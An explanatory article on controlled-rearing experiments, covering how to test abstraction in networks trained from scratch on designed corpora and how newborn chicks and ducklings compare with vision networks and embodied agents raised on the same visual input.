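# Training Models from Scratch on Designed Corpora: Controlled-Rearing Tests of Abstraction

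## Why raise a learner on known experience

Controlled rearing is a method for studying how experience shapes what a learner can do. The experimenter controls all the relevant experience a learner has before a test, then presents cases absent from that experience. The method comes from research on animals, notably newborn chicks that grow up seeing only what the experimenter shows them. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists now apply it to artificial neural networks, which they train on text, images or strings of symbols whose full content they know. Many of the experiments concern abstraction. In these experiments, a learner counts as having abstracted a relation or rule if its response carries over to items it has never met in that relation.

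Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the need for this method more pressing. The most capable of them, known as frontier models, learn from vast amounts of text that their developers mostly do not disclose. When such a model solves a logic puzzle, an outsider cannot tell whether the training text included that puzzle or a close variant. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, recommends using fresh puzzles. This helps, but a fresh puzzle can still differ from one in the training text only in its wording.

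*Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) uses the phrase "a beautiful five days in Texas" to show how many steps lie between repetition and generalization. A model that had only memorized the phrase would have no basis for accepting "a beautiful four days in Texas". One that generalized slightly might accept New York in place of Texas. Accepting "an astonishing 200 pages" requires more than swapping one word for a similar one, and rejecting "a blue five pencils" requires still more, because colour adjectives do not fit this pattern in English. Placing a model on this scale requires knowing which such phrases it saw in training. Research on children faces the same obstacle. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (Wang, Shi and Misra, 2026) notes that studies of how people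 learn the limits on verb use estimate exposure from public collections of speech and text, because the learner's own history is unavailable.

### Designed corpora and some basic terms

A corpus is a body of training material, usually text. Researchers make a designed corpus by generating or filtering the material so that they know what it contains and what it leaves out. They can list every line if they generate the whole corpus with a program, but if they remove parts of ordinary text, how well they know the result depends on how accurate the filter is.

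A known corpus is of little use if the learner has already been trained on other data. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numerical weights, which training adjusts to reduce error. Training from scratch means starting from random weights rather than weights already adjusted on other data. According to *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), convolutional networks (a type designed for images) trained from scratch to judge whether two shapes are the same tend to memorize the training examples. Some networks that were first trained on other images extended the judgement to unfamiliar kinds of shape with nearly 100% accuracy. Their success is harder to interpret because they may have learned the relation from the earlier images.

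Many of the experiments on language and symbols use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of words or other symbols, and the most common variant learns by predicting the next one (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A component called attention determines how much each earlier item contributes to the prediction.

In-weights learning is learning through changes to a network's weights. In-context learning is the use of information in the input while the weights stay fixed, as when a user types three solved examples above a fourth problem. The distinction matters for a rearing experiment because the experimenter has to count solved examples in the test input as part of the network's experience.

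After training, researchers test the network. In-distribution test cases are drawn in the same way as the training cases, while out-of-distribution cases differ from them in some stated way, for instance by using new symbols. A transfer test uses cases absent from training, chosen so that rival accounts of what the network learned predict different answers. Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's internal activity.

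### A worked example with 20 symbols

Suppose a network has to label ordered pairs of letters as "same" or "different", using the 20 letters from A to T. These letters form 400 ordered pairs, of which 20 are "same", such as AA, and 380 are "different", such as AB. The experimenter withholds the five letters P to T from training. The network trains on the 225 pairs formed from the other 15 letters, of which 15 are "same" and 210 are "different".

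A learner could master this material by storing the 225 pairs and their labels in a lookup table, or by comparing the two letters and responding to the relation between them. Both methods give the same answers on every trained pair, so only new pairs, such as PP and PQ, can distinguish them. The table has no entry for these. The five withheld letters form 25 pairs among themselves, 5 "same" and 20 "different".

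Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) generalize this logic in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* They describe a task with templates, here αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1, where the Greek letters stand for any two distinct symbols. A learner generalizes on unseen symbols if it correctly labels every string that fits a template, including strings of symbols that never occurred in training.

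However, a learner that always answers "different" gets 20 of the 25 pairs right, a score of 80%, without comparing anything. The 150 pairs that combine an old letter with a new one are all "different", so adding them to the test would raise that learner's score to 170 out of 175, or 97%.

### The controls a test needs

The obvious remedy is to give "same" and "different" cases equal weight. The experimenter can use all five new "same" pairs and five of the "different" ones, or score the two classes separately and average the results. Either way, the score for always giving one answer drops to 50%. Ten test items are very few, though. A learner that guessed at random would get eight or more right about one time in eighteen, so real experiments need far more symbols than this example.

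Balance also matters in training. Here "different" pairs outnumber "same" pairs by 14 to 1, so a network can reach 93% accuracy on the training set without learning anything about sameness. The individual items need balancing as well as the labels. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes work in which an incompletely balanced design allowed pigeons to succeed through associations with particular items.

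Even a balanced score means little until simple learners have taken the same test. A lookup table with a default answer is one such baseline. A nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each new case the label of the most similar trained case, is a more demanding one. Suppose the letters are images, that P and R both look more like B than like any other trained letter, and that Q, S and T each resemble some other trained letter of their own. This learner treats PP as BB and correctly answers "same". It treats QS as a pair of unlike letters and is right again. It fails only on PR and RP, which it also takes for BB. Its score on the 25 new pairs is 23, or 92%, with no use of the relation at all, and balancing the labels would not expose it. The informative items are pairs of look-alikes. With language, the corresponding baseline is often a model that predicts each word from the few words before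 it. Misra and Mahowald ran two of these on their test of a rare English phrase pattern, and both scored 0%, where guessing would give 6.25%. (An item counted as correct only if the proper phrase beat four corrupted versions, and four coin tosses all come up heads one time in sixteen.)

An untrained baseline is the score of the same network before any training. It shows how much the architecture and the test contribute, which can be a lot. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer in which only the final layer is trained and all other weights keep their random starting values. They proved that, with enough varied data, even this network labels unseen symbols correctly. Attention compares the items in a sequence with one another, and comparing P with P gives much the same result as comparing A with A. So if a probe can detect "same" in a trained transformer, the researcher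 should train an identical probe on the untrained network, because the relation may have been detectable before training.

Other architectures offer less help. In a fully connected network, which has no attention, each letter in each position can have its own input. Exchanging the inputs for P and Q in second place would then change nothing in training, because neither letter occurs there, so the network has no basis for answering PP differently from PQ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use a symmetry of this kind to prove that such networks fail on unseen symbols however large the training set. Yet *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports that a fully connected network was trained on half of a symbol set and then labelled pairs from the other half almost perfectly, once the whole set exceeded about 4,096 symbols. The two findings may differ because of how the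 symbols enter the network, since the symmetry breaks down if symbols share features instead of having separate inputs.

Variety matters for transformers too. The bound that Boix-Adserà and colleagues derive for the error on an unseen string is

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ sets the accepted risk that the bound fails, C is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. In the example above, any one of the 15 training letters appears in 2 out of every 15 "different" pairs, which gives ρ = 7.5. Showing the network the same 225 pairs again and again raises n but leaves ρ where it was. Only more symbols will shrink the second term.

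Finally, researchers repeat the training with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data, and it can change the outcome. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained a language model called RoBERTa on different bodies of text and tested its grammar. It averaged 59.4% after training on a mixed corpus and 62.6% on film and television subtitles. But the standard deviation for the mixed corpus was 4.9 points across two seeds, so a single run on each corpus could easily have reversed the order.

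### What success on a transfer test rules out

Psychologists studied these problems in animals long before anyone raised them about transformers. An associative explanation attributes success to learned links between particular stimuli and responses, or to surface similarity, rather than to a general rule. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample and has to choose which of two other stimuli is the same. Colombo and Scarf distinguish three ways of doing this. The animal may memorize whole displays, of which there are only four when the task uses two stimuli. It may learn separate links, such as "if the sample is a circle, choose the circle". Or it may apply a general concept of matching. The first two are tied to the trained stimuli, so immediate success with new stimuli is evidence against them.

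A test with new stimuli can rule out similarity as an explanation only if those stimuli are unlike the old ones. Pigeons trained with red and green did reasonably well with yellow and blue, but Colombo and Scarf note that pigeons treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green. Like the nearest-neighbour learner with its look-alike letters, these birds could have succeeded by responding to each new stimulus as they had to a similar old one.

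New stimuli cannot rule out every associative account. If the task shows large arrays of identical or assorted pictures, an animal can respond to how varied the array is overall. If the sample always comes before the options, the animal can choose whatever it saw most recently, a possibility that Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015) raise in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*. Recency works for every picture, however unfamiliar, so the experimenter has to change the procedure to test for it.

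Maes and colleagues put more weight on a design by the psychologists Shanks and Darby, in which similarity and a rule predict opposite answers. Participants learn that cues A and B each lead to an outcome alone but not together, while C and D lead to it together but not alone. Both cases follow the rule that a pair has the opposite outcome to its parts. Participants also learn that I and J each lead to the outcome, without seeing the two together, and that K and L together do not, without seeing either alone. In the unseen cases, someone who goes by similarity will expect the outcome from I and J together but not from K or L alone, and someone who applies the rule will expect the reverse. Participants who had learned the training cases accurately tended to follow the rule, and those who had learned them less well followed similarity. Researchers on both sides of the debate largely accept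 that simple associative accounts cannot explain the rule-following pattern.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, observes that pigeons tend to fear novelty, so their accuracy may fall with new stimuli for reasons unrelated to the concept. A test can also hide what a learner has acquired by requiring the wrong kind of response. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that large standard transformers fail to copy a symbol absent from training because they have never learned to produce it as an output, although transformers can learn to judge whether two such symbols match.

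### From animals to language models

Feng and colleagues define controlled rearing for language models as changing the training data while holding the model constant. They credit the term to a 2023 publication by their co-author Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist, and trace the practice to cognitive science of the 1990s. In *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, Frank (2023) also proposed using language models as a model system for studying how language and reasoning emerge. Lin connects the term with research on newborn chicks in comparative psychology. In 2026, Wang and colleagues called controlled rearing a "burgeoning program". When researchers remove chosen parts of ordinary text, the method is also called filtered corpus training.

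The comparison with animals is about experimental control. Raising two copies of a learner on corpora that differ in one respect shows what that difference causes, and nobody could do this with a child's entire experience of language. The comparison does not imply that networks learn as animals or children do. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, take up an older suggestion that researchers treat networks as "animal models", meaning simplified stand-ins that yield hypotheses for later tests on people. They add that there are few established links between the parts of a language model and the parts of human cognition. Wang and colleagues are similarly cautious, and use their networks to find out what general statistical learning can achieve from a given input.

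A learner whose experience is controlled still starts with built-in structure. A transformer with random weights already has a mechanism for comparing one symbol with another, and a chick hatches with a brain that evolution has shaped. Controlled rearing determines only what the learner encounters after that point, so success on the test may still depend partly on this initial structure.

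## What newborn birds learn in a controlled environment

Domestic chicks suit controlled rearing because they can manage without a parent. Newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a caregiver, whose moving body gives them extensive experience with objects. A chick can explore its surroundings on its first day, so an experimenter can incubate the eggs in darkness, move each hatchling to its own chamber in the dark, and control what it sees from then on. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes a chamber with a computer screen at each end. Food and water lie in transparent troughs, and the food is grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. The only objects the chick sees are the virtual ones on the screens.

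The method continues an older tradition of deprivation experiments, in which researchers withhold a normal kind of experience and observe what fails to develop. For example, Wood and Wood (2024) note in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* that rats that grow up watching nature films with the frames in scrambled order develop fewer complex cells (a type of neuron) in the primary visual cortex.

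### Imprinting as a test

Soon after hatching, chicks and ducklings become attached to a conspicuous object, normally their mother, and try to stay close to it. This process, called imprinting, lets experimenters test the birds without rewards. They show the familiar object on one screen and another object on the opposite screen, and measure where the bird spends its time. With rewarded training, an animal might learn the correct answer from feedback during the test. The chicks in Wood and Wood's 2015 experiment got no feedback, and their accuracy stayed level over seven days of testing.

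Birds do not always prefer what is familiar, however. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) reviews an experiment in which chicks could press a pedal to see either a familiar or an unfamiliar colour. After 15 minutes of exposure to one colour, they pressed to see the unfamiliar one, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. Long exposure to a second object can also override the first attachment, at least for a time. A chick that shows no preference may therefore be unable to tell two objects apart, or it may be equally drawn to both.

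### One object seen through 60 degrees

The psychologist Justin Wood used this method to test whether newborns could recognize an object from angles they had never seen (*Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience*, 2013). He raised chicks for a week with a single virtual object that rotated through a range of 60 degrees. In the second week he showed them new views of the object, and most of the chicks recognized it.

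In their 2024 paper, Wood and Wood set out this procedure in detail and give results for 11 chicks raised in this way. Each chick faced 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new, in 168 trials of 20 minutes. Its own object appeared on one screen. On the other was an unfamiliar object of similar size, colour and motion. A camera recorded how long the chick spent in the zone beside each screen, and the score for a trial was

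time near own object / (time near own object + time near unfamiliar object).

A score above one half counted as a correct choice. All 11 chicks performed well above chance.

The test was demanding because the unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had watched its own object during the first week. Pixel by pixel, the unfamiliar object was therefore more similar to what the chick had already seen than the chick's own object was from any of the new angles. The nearest-neighbour learner described earlier would have gone to the wrong screen.

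Wood and Wood's 2015 experiment checked this with explicit models and gave the chicks much less to learn from. Ten chicks saw only three images of an object, 15 degrees apart, which changed abruptly once a second. They preferred their own object in 59% of trials. Six of the ten did better than chance individually, or five if the familiar view is left out. A model that compared pixels identified the right object in 20% of the test conditions, and a model of early processing in the visual cortex did so in 28%. By a comparable measure, the chicks as a group were right in 35 of 54 conditions, or 65%. They also preferred their own object when it appeared from the familiar angle, so they were not simply choosing whatever looked newer.

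These results rule out overall image similarity as the explanation, but a chick might still recognize its object by one distinctive part. Wood and Wood found that accuracy fell when less of the object was visible, and they cite work in which adult rats distinguished the same two objects by features smaller than the whole object. A chick that recognizes one part from many angles has generalized across viewpoints, but it may not represent the complete shape.

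### The experience that recognition depends on

Later experiments showed that the kind of visual experience matters as well as the amount. Wood and Wood (2024) reared 12 chicks with a line drawing of an object, without colour, texture or shading, and tested them with line drawings. As a group, they performed at chance despite more than 100 hours of exposure. Four of the 12 beat chance individually, but they did much worse than chicks raised with the full object.

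The drawings had also produced a weaker attachment, perhaps because of their colour, and this alone could have lowered the scores. Wood and Wood therefore ran a further experiment with flat red shapes, either filled in or outlined. The two groups of chicks became equally attached to their shapes. Those raised with filled shapes could tell familiar shapes from new ones, but those raised with outlines showed no sign of doing so.

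These results don't show that chicks cannot understand drawings. Adult pigeons recognize objects in line drawings, and Wood and Wood leave open whether a chick raised with solid objects would recognize drawings of them. They also point out that chicks raised in a richer world of drawings might have learned to recognize objects. Chicks that showed no preference between two drawings may have seen the difference but treated both as the same kind of thing, they add.

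Motion also affects what chicks learn to recognize. Wood and Wood summarize earlier studies in which chicks raised with fast-moving objects did not recognize them from new viewpoints or at new speeds, and chicks raised with objects that changed in jumps were worse at telling their own object from others. They conclude that object recognition requires experience with objects that move slowly and change smoothly. "Requires" may be too strong, since some chicks in the 2015 experiment succeeded after seeing only three images in abrupt alternation. Their group did worse than the chicks in Wood's 2013 study, but it had also seen fewer images and a narrower range of angles, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

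### Rearing chicks against object permanence

Object permanence is the expectation that objects continue to exist when out of sight. An animal raised in a normal environment could be born with this expectation or learn it, because hidden objects do persist there. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, distinguished these possibilities by raising chicks in virtual worlds that gave either no evidence for permanence or consistent evidence against it.

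Their first experiment used eight chicks. For four days each chick saw one object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing ever hid it. In the tests that followed, when the chick approached the object, a screen rose from the floor on each side of it. In some trials the object moved behind one of the screens. In others a screen slid across to cover the object and then returned to its place, apparently carrying the object with it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time beside the screen hiding the object when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had moved.

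In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind one of two screens always came out from behind the same screen. Another four grew up in an unnatural world, where the object always came out from behind the other screen. Both worlds were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. A learner that simply picked up the regularities in its input would wait at the opposite screen in the unnatural world. But all four chicks raised in that world spent more time at the screen where the object had disappeared, as did the chicks from the natural world.

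Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and resists contrary evidence. Each group in the second experiment had only four birds, although the many trials made each bird's preference clear. The second experiment may also have a simpler explanation, since a chick that went to wherever it last saw the object would choose the same screen without any expectation about hidden objects. This explains the moving-screen result in the first experiment less well, because the object was last visible in the middle of the room, but a chick could produce that result by following the screen that had covered the object.

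The resistance to contrary evidence has limits. Wood and colleagues report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. The jumps had no effect only when they happened out of sight.

### "Same" and "different" in ducklings

Recognizing one object from many angles is a form of generalization, but it does not involve a relation between objects. In 2016 the Oxford zoologists Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik tested whether newly hatched ducklings could learn such a relation. They imprinted each duckling on a moving pair of objects that were either the same or different. After half an hour in darkness, the duckling could follow either of two new pairs, one with matching objects and one with different objects. It passed if it preferred the pair with the trained relation. The objects varied in shape in one experiment and in colour in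 the other. Researchers have found such learning in older animals too, but usually only after long training with rewards.

Lifelines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* reports success for 32 of 47 ducklings tested on shape and 45 of 66 tested on colour, or 77 of 113 (68%) overall. If every duckling had chosen at random, results at least this good would occur about one time in 100 for shape and about one time in 400 for colour.

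These odds assume that each duckling had a clear preference, and that assumption became the point of dispute. Suppose one duckling approaches the matching pair 11 times and the other pair 10 times, while a second duckling splits 20 to 1. An analysis that records only which pair each bird approached more often treats the two birds alike, while one that requires each bird's margin to exceed chance would exclude the first.

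*Science* published two critical comments in 2017. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a statistically more robust analysis called the conclusions into question. He told Gizmodo that his reanalysis of the published data gave a much higher P value, meaning that chance could more easily have produced the result. Langbein and Puppe objected to how the original analysis assigned preferences to individual ducklings. Martinho and Kacelnik replied, in *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, that their analysis remained the most appropriate one for their data and design. The exchange left the strength of the effect uncertain, and a new experiment with an analysis fixed in advance would do more to settle it than further work on the same data.

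Better statistics would still not show what the ducklings had responded to. As with the arrays of pictures described earlier, overall variety is a possible cue. Entropy is a standard measure of it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the proportion of items of kind i. Any pair of identical objects has an entropy of 0 bits, and any pair of different objects has an entropy of 1 bit. A duckling could therefore pass the test by preferring a familiar level of variety.

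Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, tested whether ducklings can learn such a preference. Each face of a foam cube carried a grid of nine squares, either all one colour or a mixture. Twelve ducklings spent 90 minutes with three mixed cubes in turn, twelve with three plain ones, and a control group of twelve saw none. All then chose between a new mixed cube and a new plain one. Of the ducklings raised with mixed cubes, 10 of 12 approached the mixed cube more often in the first test. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the chance of this preference at 82% for that group, 45% for the control group and 40% for the ducklings raised with plain cubes. These estimates are rough because the groups were small. The differences faded over five tests, probably because the ducklings began to imprint on the test cubes as well.

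Ducklings can thus learn to prefer variety, but those raised with plain cubes did not significantly prefer the plain test cube. The choice of colours may have contributed, because these ducklings had seen three plain colours and the plain test cube was a fourth, while the mixed cube contained colours they knew. Martinho-Truswell and colleagues acknowledge that ducklings in the earlier study may have been responding to variety or symmetry rather than to sameness.

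### Order and repetition in patterns of shapes

The patterns ABC and CAB contain the same three shapes in a different order, so they differ in arrangement but not in variety. Rosa-Salva, Fiser and colleagues (2018), in *Spontaneous Learning of Visual Structures in Domestic Chicks*, imprinted 64 female chicks on one of these two arrangements for six days and then let them walk in a running wheel towards either. On average, the chicks covered 57.8% of their distance towards the familiar arrangement, a small but statistically significant preference.

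However, the two arrangements also have different shapes at their ends, A and C in one and C and B in the other, so a chick could succeed by remembering only the ends. In a second experiment, chicks that had imprinted on a triplet chose between a fragment with two neighbouring shapes, such as AB, and one that joined the two end shapes, as in AC. The chicks preferred the one with the end shapes. They had learned something about position, but every test used the shapes from rearing, so the result does not show abstraction.

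The same limit applies to work on sequences in time. In *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* (2020), Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues showed 128 chicks a two-hour stream in which a square always preceded a cross and a circle always preceded a triangle, while the order of the two pairs was random. The chicks then chose between this stream and one with the same shapes in a largely random order. Females spent 64% of their time near the familiar stream. Males spent 46%, which did not differ reliably from chance. An earlier study by the same group used a different strain of chicken and found that both sexes preferred the unfamiliar stream.

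Wood's group had found no such learning. Their 12 chicks recognized the shapes from a sequence but did not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar transitions between them. Santolin and colleagues suggest that opposite preferences in males and females may have cancelled out, because Wood's study did not separate the sexes. They also point to its small sample and its long, repeated tests, during which the chicks may have imprinted on the new sequence. These explanations are plausible, but if a preference for either the familiar or the new can count as learning, researchers need to specify in advance which one they expect. Santolin and colleagues did expect the females in their 2020 study to favour the familiar stream, based on earlier imprinting research.

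AAB and ABA come closer to an abstract rule, because they differ in where the repetition falls and any two shapes can fill them. Santolin and colleagues cite an experiment in which chicks learned to follow these patterns, but it used conditioning, so it lacked imprinting's advantage of needing no training. Both patterns have an entropy of 0.92 bits, so chicks could not have told them apart by overall variety. They could still have used symmetry, since ABA reads the same in both directions and AAB does not, or the adjacent identical shapes in AAB. Ruling out both cues would take further patterns, even if chicks extended the distinction to shapes they had never seen.

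### What hatching in darkness leaves uncontrolled

Chicks hatched in darkness have no earlier experience with objects, but their brains already have some structure. McCabe reviews evidence that chicks with no visual experience prefer to approach things with the features of a head and face, including a stuffed polecat, and are drawn to objects that seem to move by themselves. The visual system is also active before hatching. Wood and colleagues describe waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before the eyes open. These waves are compact and move along continuous paths, much as objects do, and may prepare the brain to expect objects to persist. If so, object permanence might depend on a kind of experience that the experimenter does not control.

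Good designs can separate some of these influences from learning. If half the birds imprint on "same" and half on "different", an inborn preference for one relation will help one group and hinder the other. Birds that receive no exposure, like the control group in the study with coloured cubes, serve as an untrained baseline. Neither precaution shows where the ability to detect the relation comes from. Ducklings may have evolved the ability to tell the two relations apart, with exposure determining only which one they prefer. When researchers train neural networks on what the chicks saw, they can at least examine and change the networks' initial state.

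## Neural networks trained on what the chicks saw

The chicks in Wood's 2013 experiment recognized an object from new angles after a week in which they saw no other object. That week may have provided a lot of data, because a chick gets a slightly different image each time it takes a step or turns its head. The chicks may therefore not be far more efficient learners than image-recognition networks, even though those networks usually train on millions of images from thousands of categories. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested this idea by building a digital twin (a simulation) of the chamber and training networks on images recorded inside it.

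### How the digital twin works

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe the full method in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They started from Wood's data on 35 chicks. Each chick had grown up with one of two objects, seen from either the front or the side, giving four rearing conditions. The researchers rebuilt the chamber in Unity, a video game engine, with the same proportions and objects on its screens.

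A virtual agent with a camera on its head then moved through this chamber. It went to a random spot while keeping its gaze on the object, turned its head 30 degrees each way around three axes, and then moved to another spot. The researchers collected 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each rearing condition and used 10,000 of them in most of their first experiment.

They trained networks on these images from random weights, using self-supervised learning. The training task comes from the images themselves, so nobody has to label them. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from the list. A method called SimCLR makes two distorted copies of each image, for instance by blurring it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar lists that differ from those of other images. The numbers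 in these lists are the network's features.

After training, the researchers froze the weights and fed the network new images of both objects, recorded in the simulated test phase. Each image produced 512 features, z₁ to z₅₁₂. A linear classifier, which is a simple kind of probe, combined them into one score:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂ + b.

A score above zero meant one object and a score below zero meant the other. The researchers used labelled images from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges to set the classifier's weights, w₁ to w₅₁₂ and b, and tested it on the remaining range. They repeated this until they had tested it on every range. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

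### What training added

The first experiment compared five learning methods in an 18-layer convolutional network. Average scores ranged from 68.5% for an autoencoder variant to 82.6% for SimCLR. All five methods beat chance in all four rearing conditions. They still did when the classifier learned from a single viewpoint range, but their scores were lower.

Part of this success came from the architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image and combines neighbouring regions step by step, which suits it to images before it has learned anything. Pandey and colleagues found that untrained networks scored from 60.1% (10 layers) to 76.1% (34 layers). The untrained 34-layer network outscored the weakest trained 18-layer network.

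Training helped the smaller networks most. The 10-layer network rose from 60.1% to 88.9% with SimCLR, the best result, while the 34-layer network gained only 4.2 points. The clearest evidence of learning comes from a four-layer network trained by a different method. It scored 52.5% before training, close to chance, and 77.2% afterwards.

Pandey and colleagues also trained the same kinds of networks on video from cameras that graduate students wore during their daily activities. The video showed neither virtual object. Of the 11 types, seven scored higher after training on the students' video, two scored higher after training in the chamber, and two showed no clear difference. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a bare room with one object provides enough information to learn useful visual features. A high classifier score is not evidence that a network recognizes the object it was raised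 with, because a network can score well without training on images of that object.

### Time as a training signal

The chicks' difficulty with fast or jumping objects suggests that they use the order of images as well as their content. Pandey and colleagues therefore tested a method called contrastive learning through time. For an image at time t with features z_t, the network tries to reduce the quantity

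L = −log { [exp(sim(z_t, z_{t+1})/τ) + exp(sim(z_t, z_{t+2})/τ)] / Σ_{k≠t} exp(sim(z_t, z_k)/τ) },

where sim measures how similar two sets of features are, τ is a constant, and the sum covers the other images in the same batch. L is small when an image's features are close to those of the next two images and far from those of the rest. Three images cover about 300 milliseconds, roughly as long as neurons keep firing after an image appears. The four-layer network mentioned above learned in this way.

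Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) had already applied the method to transformers in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* A vision transformer cuts each image into patches, here 64 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and has to learn how the patches relate in space. The patches keep neighbouring pixels together, but the model still has less built-in knowledge of images than a convolutional network, so researchers generally expect it to need more data.

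With 80,000 images, the transformers matched or exceeded the chicks' scores. As the number of training images grew, transformers with three, six and nine layers improved at nearly the same rate, so the larger ones did not need more data than the smaller ones. A second type of transformer, which learns by filling in video that is 90% masked, also matched the chicks. A convolutional network that learned from the order of images outperformed the first type by 7.3% and the second by 19.6%.

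Whether transformers can learn from as few images as chicks depends on whether one counts only different images or also repeats. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an animal takes in about ten images a second, or about 3 million in its first week if it sleeps half the time. At that rate, the networks' 80,000 images amount to about four hours of experience. But the networks went through those images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

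### Do networks and chicks find the same views difficult?

A network could match the chicks' average score while succeeding and failing on different views than the chicks did, so Pandey and colleagues correlated each network's scores on the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average scores. The chicks agreed well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.84 between randomly chosen halves of the group. Of the networks that learned from the order of images, all but the smallest transformer resembled the average chick at least as closely as individual chicks did.

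This is better evidence of similarity than an equal average, but it rests on 12 views of two objects. Some views may be hard for any learner because they hide the most distinctive parts of an object. An untrained network might do poorly on the same views, so it is an important comparison for this measure too.

In a second rearing experiment, transformers were a better model of the chicks than convolutional networks were. As described earlier, chicks raised with line drawings did not, as a group, learn to recognize objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) reports that transformers also failed after training on line drawings but succeeded after training on normal objects. Convolutional networks trained with the same time-based method succeeded in both cases.

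The chicks and the networks may still have failed for different reasons. Weak attachment to the drawings may have contributed to the chicks' failure, but a network trained on recorded images forms no attachment.

### Agents that have to choose

In all these studies, the network only received images and never had to approach anything. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), Pak, Lee and colleagues gave networks virtual bodies and put them through the chicks' whole experiment. Each agent could move forward or backward, turn, or stay still. Reinforcement learning adjusted its actions to earn more reward, and its only rewards came from novelty, such as images it had failed to predict. The researchers raised 312 agents, 26 for each combination of three reward methods and four rearing conditions. They then froze the weights and gave each agent 480 test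 trials.

Few agents behaved like chicks. When the familiar object appeared opposite a blank screen, the chicks spent 88% of their time near the object, while the agents spent 59%. By this measure, every chick had imprinted, compared with 37% of the agents. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks preferred their own object across new views, but only 5% of the agents did. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which appeared from the familiar angle and was the closer match pixel by pixel. The remaining agents, about three quarters, showed neither preference.

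The novelty reward may explain why more agents passed the first test than the second. The chamber had white walls and one moving object, so an agent could have learned to approach anything that stood out from the walls. That would be enough to choose an object over a blank screen, but not to prefer one object to another.

A later version of the test added backgrounds. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024), Garimella, Pak and colleagues raised chicks with a single object rotating in front of a single background. All the chicks recognized the object against new backgrounds and from new viewpoints. None of the artificial chicks did, although the researchers tried a variety of learning algorithms. What they had learned about the object depended on the background.

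### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The experiments in which the networks appear to match the chicks measure something different from those in which they appear to fall far short. The linear classifier learns from labelled images of both objects, taken from the test phase, and only has to find some combination of features that separates them. Chicks and agents get no labels and first see the unfamiliar object during the test. Unlike the classifier, they have to treat one of the objects as familiar.

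The choice of test images also matters. In the test that the chicks and agents took, choosing by image similarity would have led to the wrong screen. For the classifier, both objects appeared from all 12 viewpoint ranges, which removed this problem.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They attached a decoder to each frozen network, trained it to reconstruct images from the rearing phase, and then measured its error on test-phase images of each object. The error was larger for the unfamiliar object with the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, so these networks retained some information about which object they had been raised with. But the difference was small. For the convolutional network, the published statistics imply about a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming equal numbers of images of the two objects. It was statistically significant because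 the comparison included thousands of images.

Finally, the agents had to act on what they had learned. A network's features may distinguish two objects even if the part that selects actions does not use the distinction. Pak and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind, perhaps in memory or decision-making, because convolutional networks can learn suitable features from the same chamber. But the agents' visual system had only two convolutional layers and was trained under different conditions, so it may not have learned those features. Running the linear classifier on the agents' own visual systems would help show whether they lacked the features or failed to use them.

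### Where the comparison with chicks is loose

The simulated images differ from what any real chick saw. The virtual agent kept its gaze on the object as it walked, whereas a real chick looks wherever it likes and can see its own wings and feet. The networks learned from a recording, so unlike chicks they had no control over what they saw next. These differences could favor either the networks or the chicks, because the fixed gaze gave the networks a steady supply of useful views, but a chick may choose more informative ones. Pandey and colleagues suggest linking the virtual camera to the head movements of a real chick.

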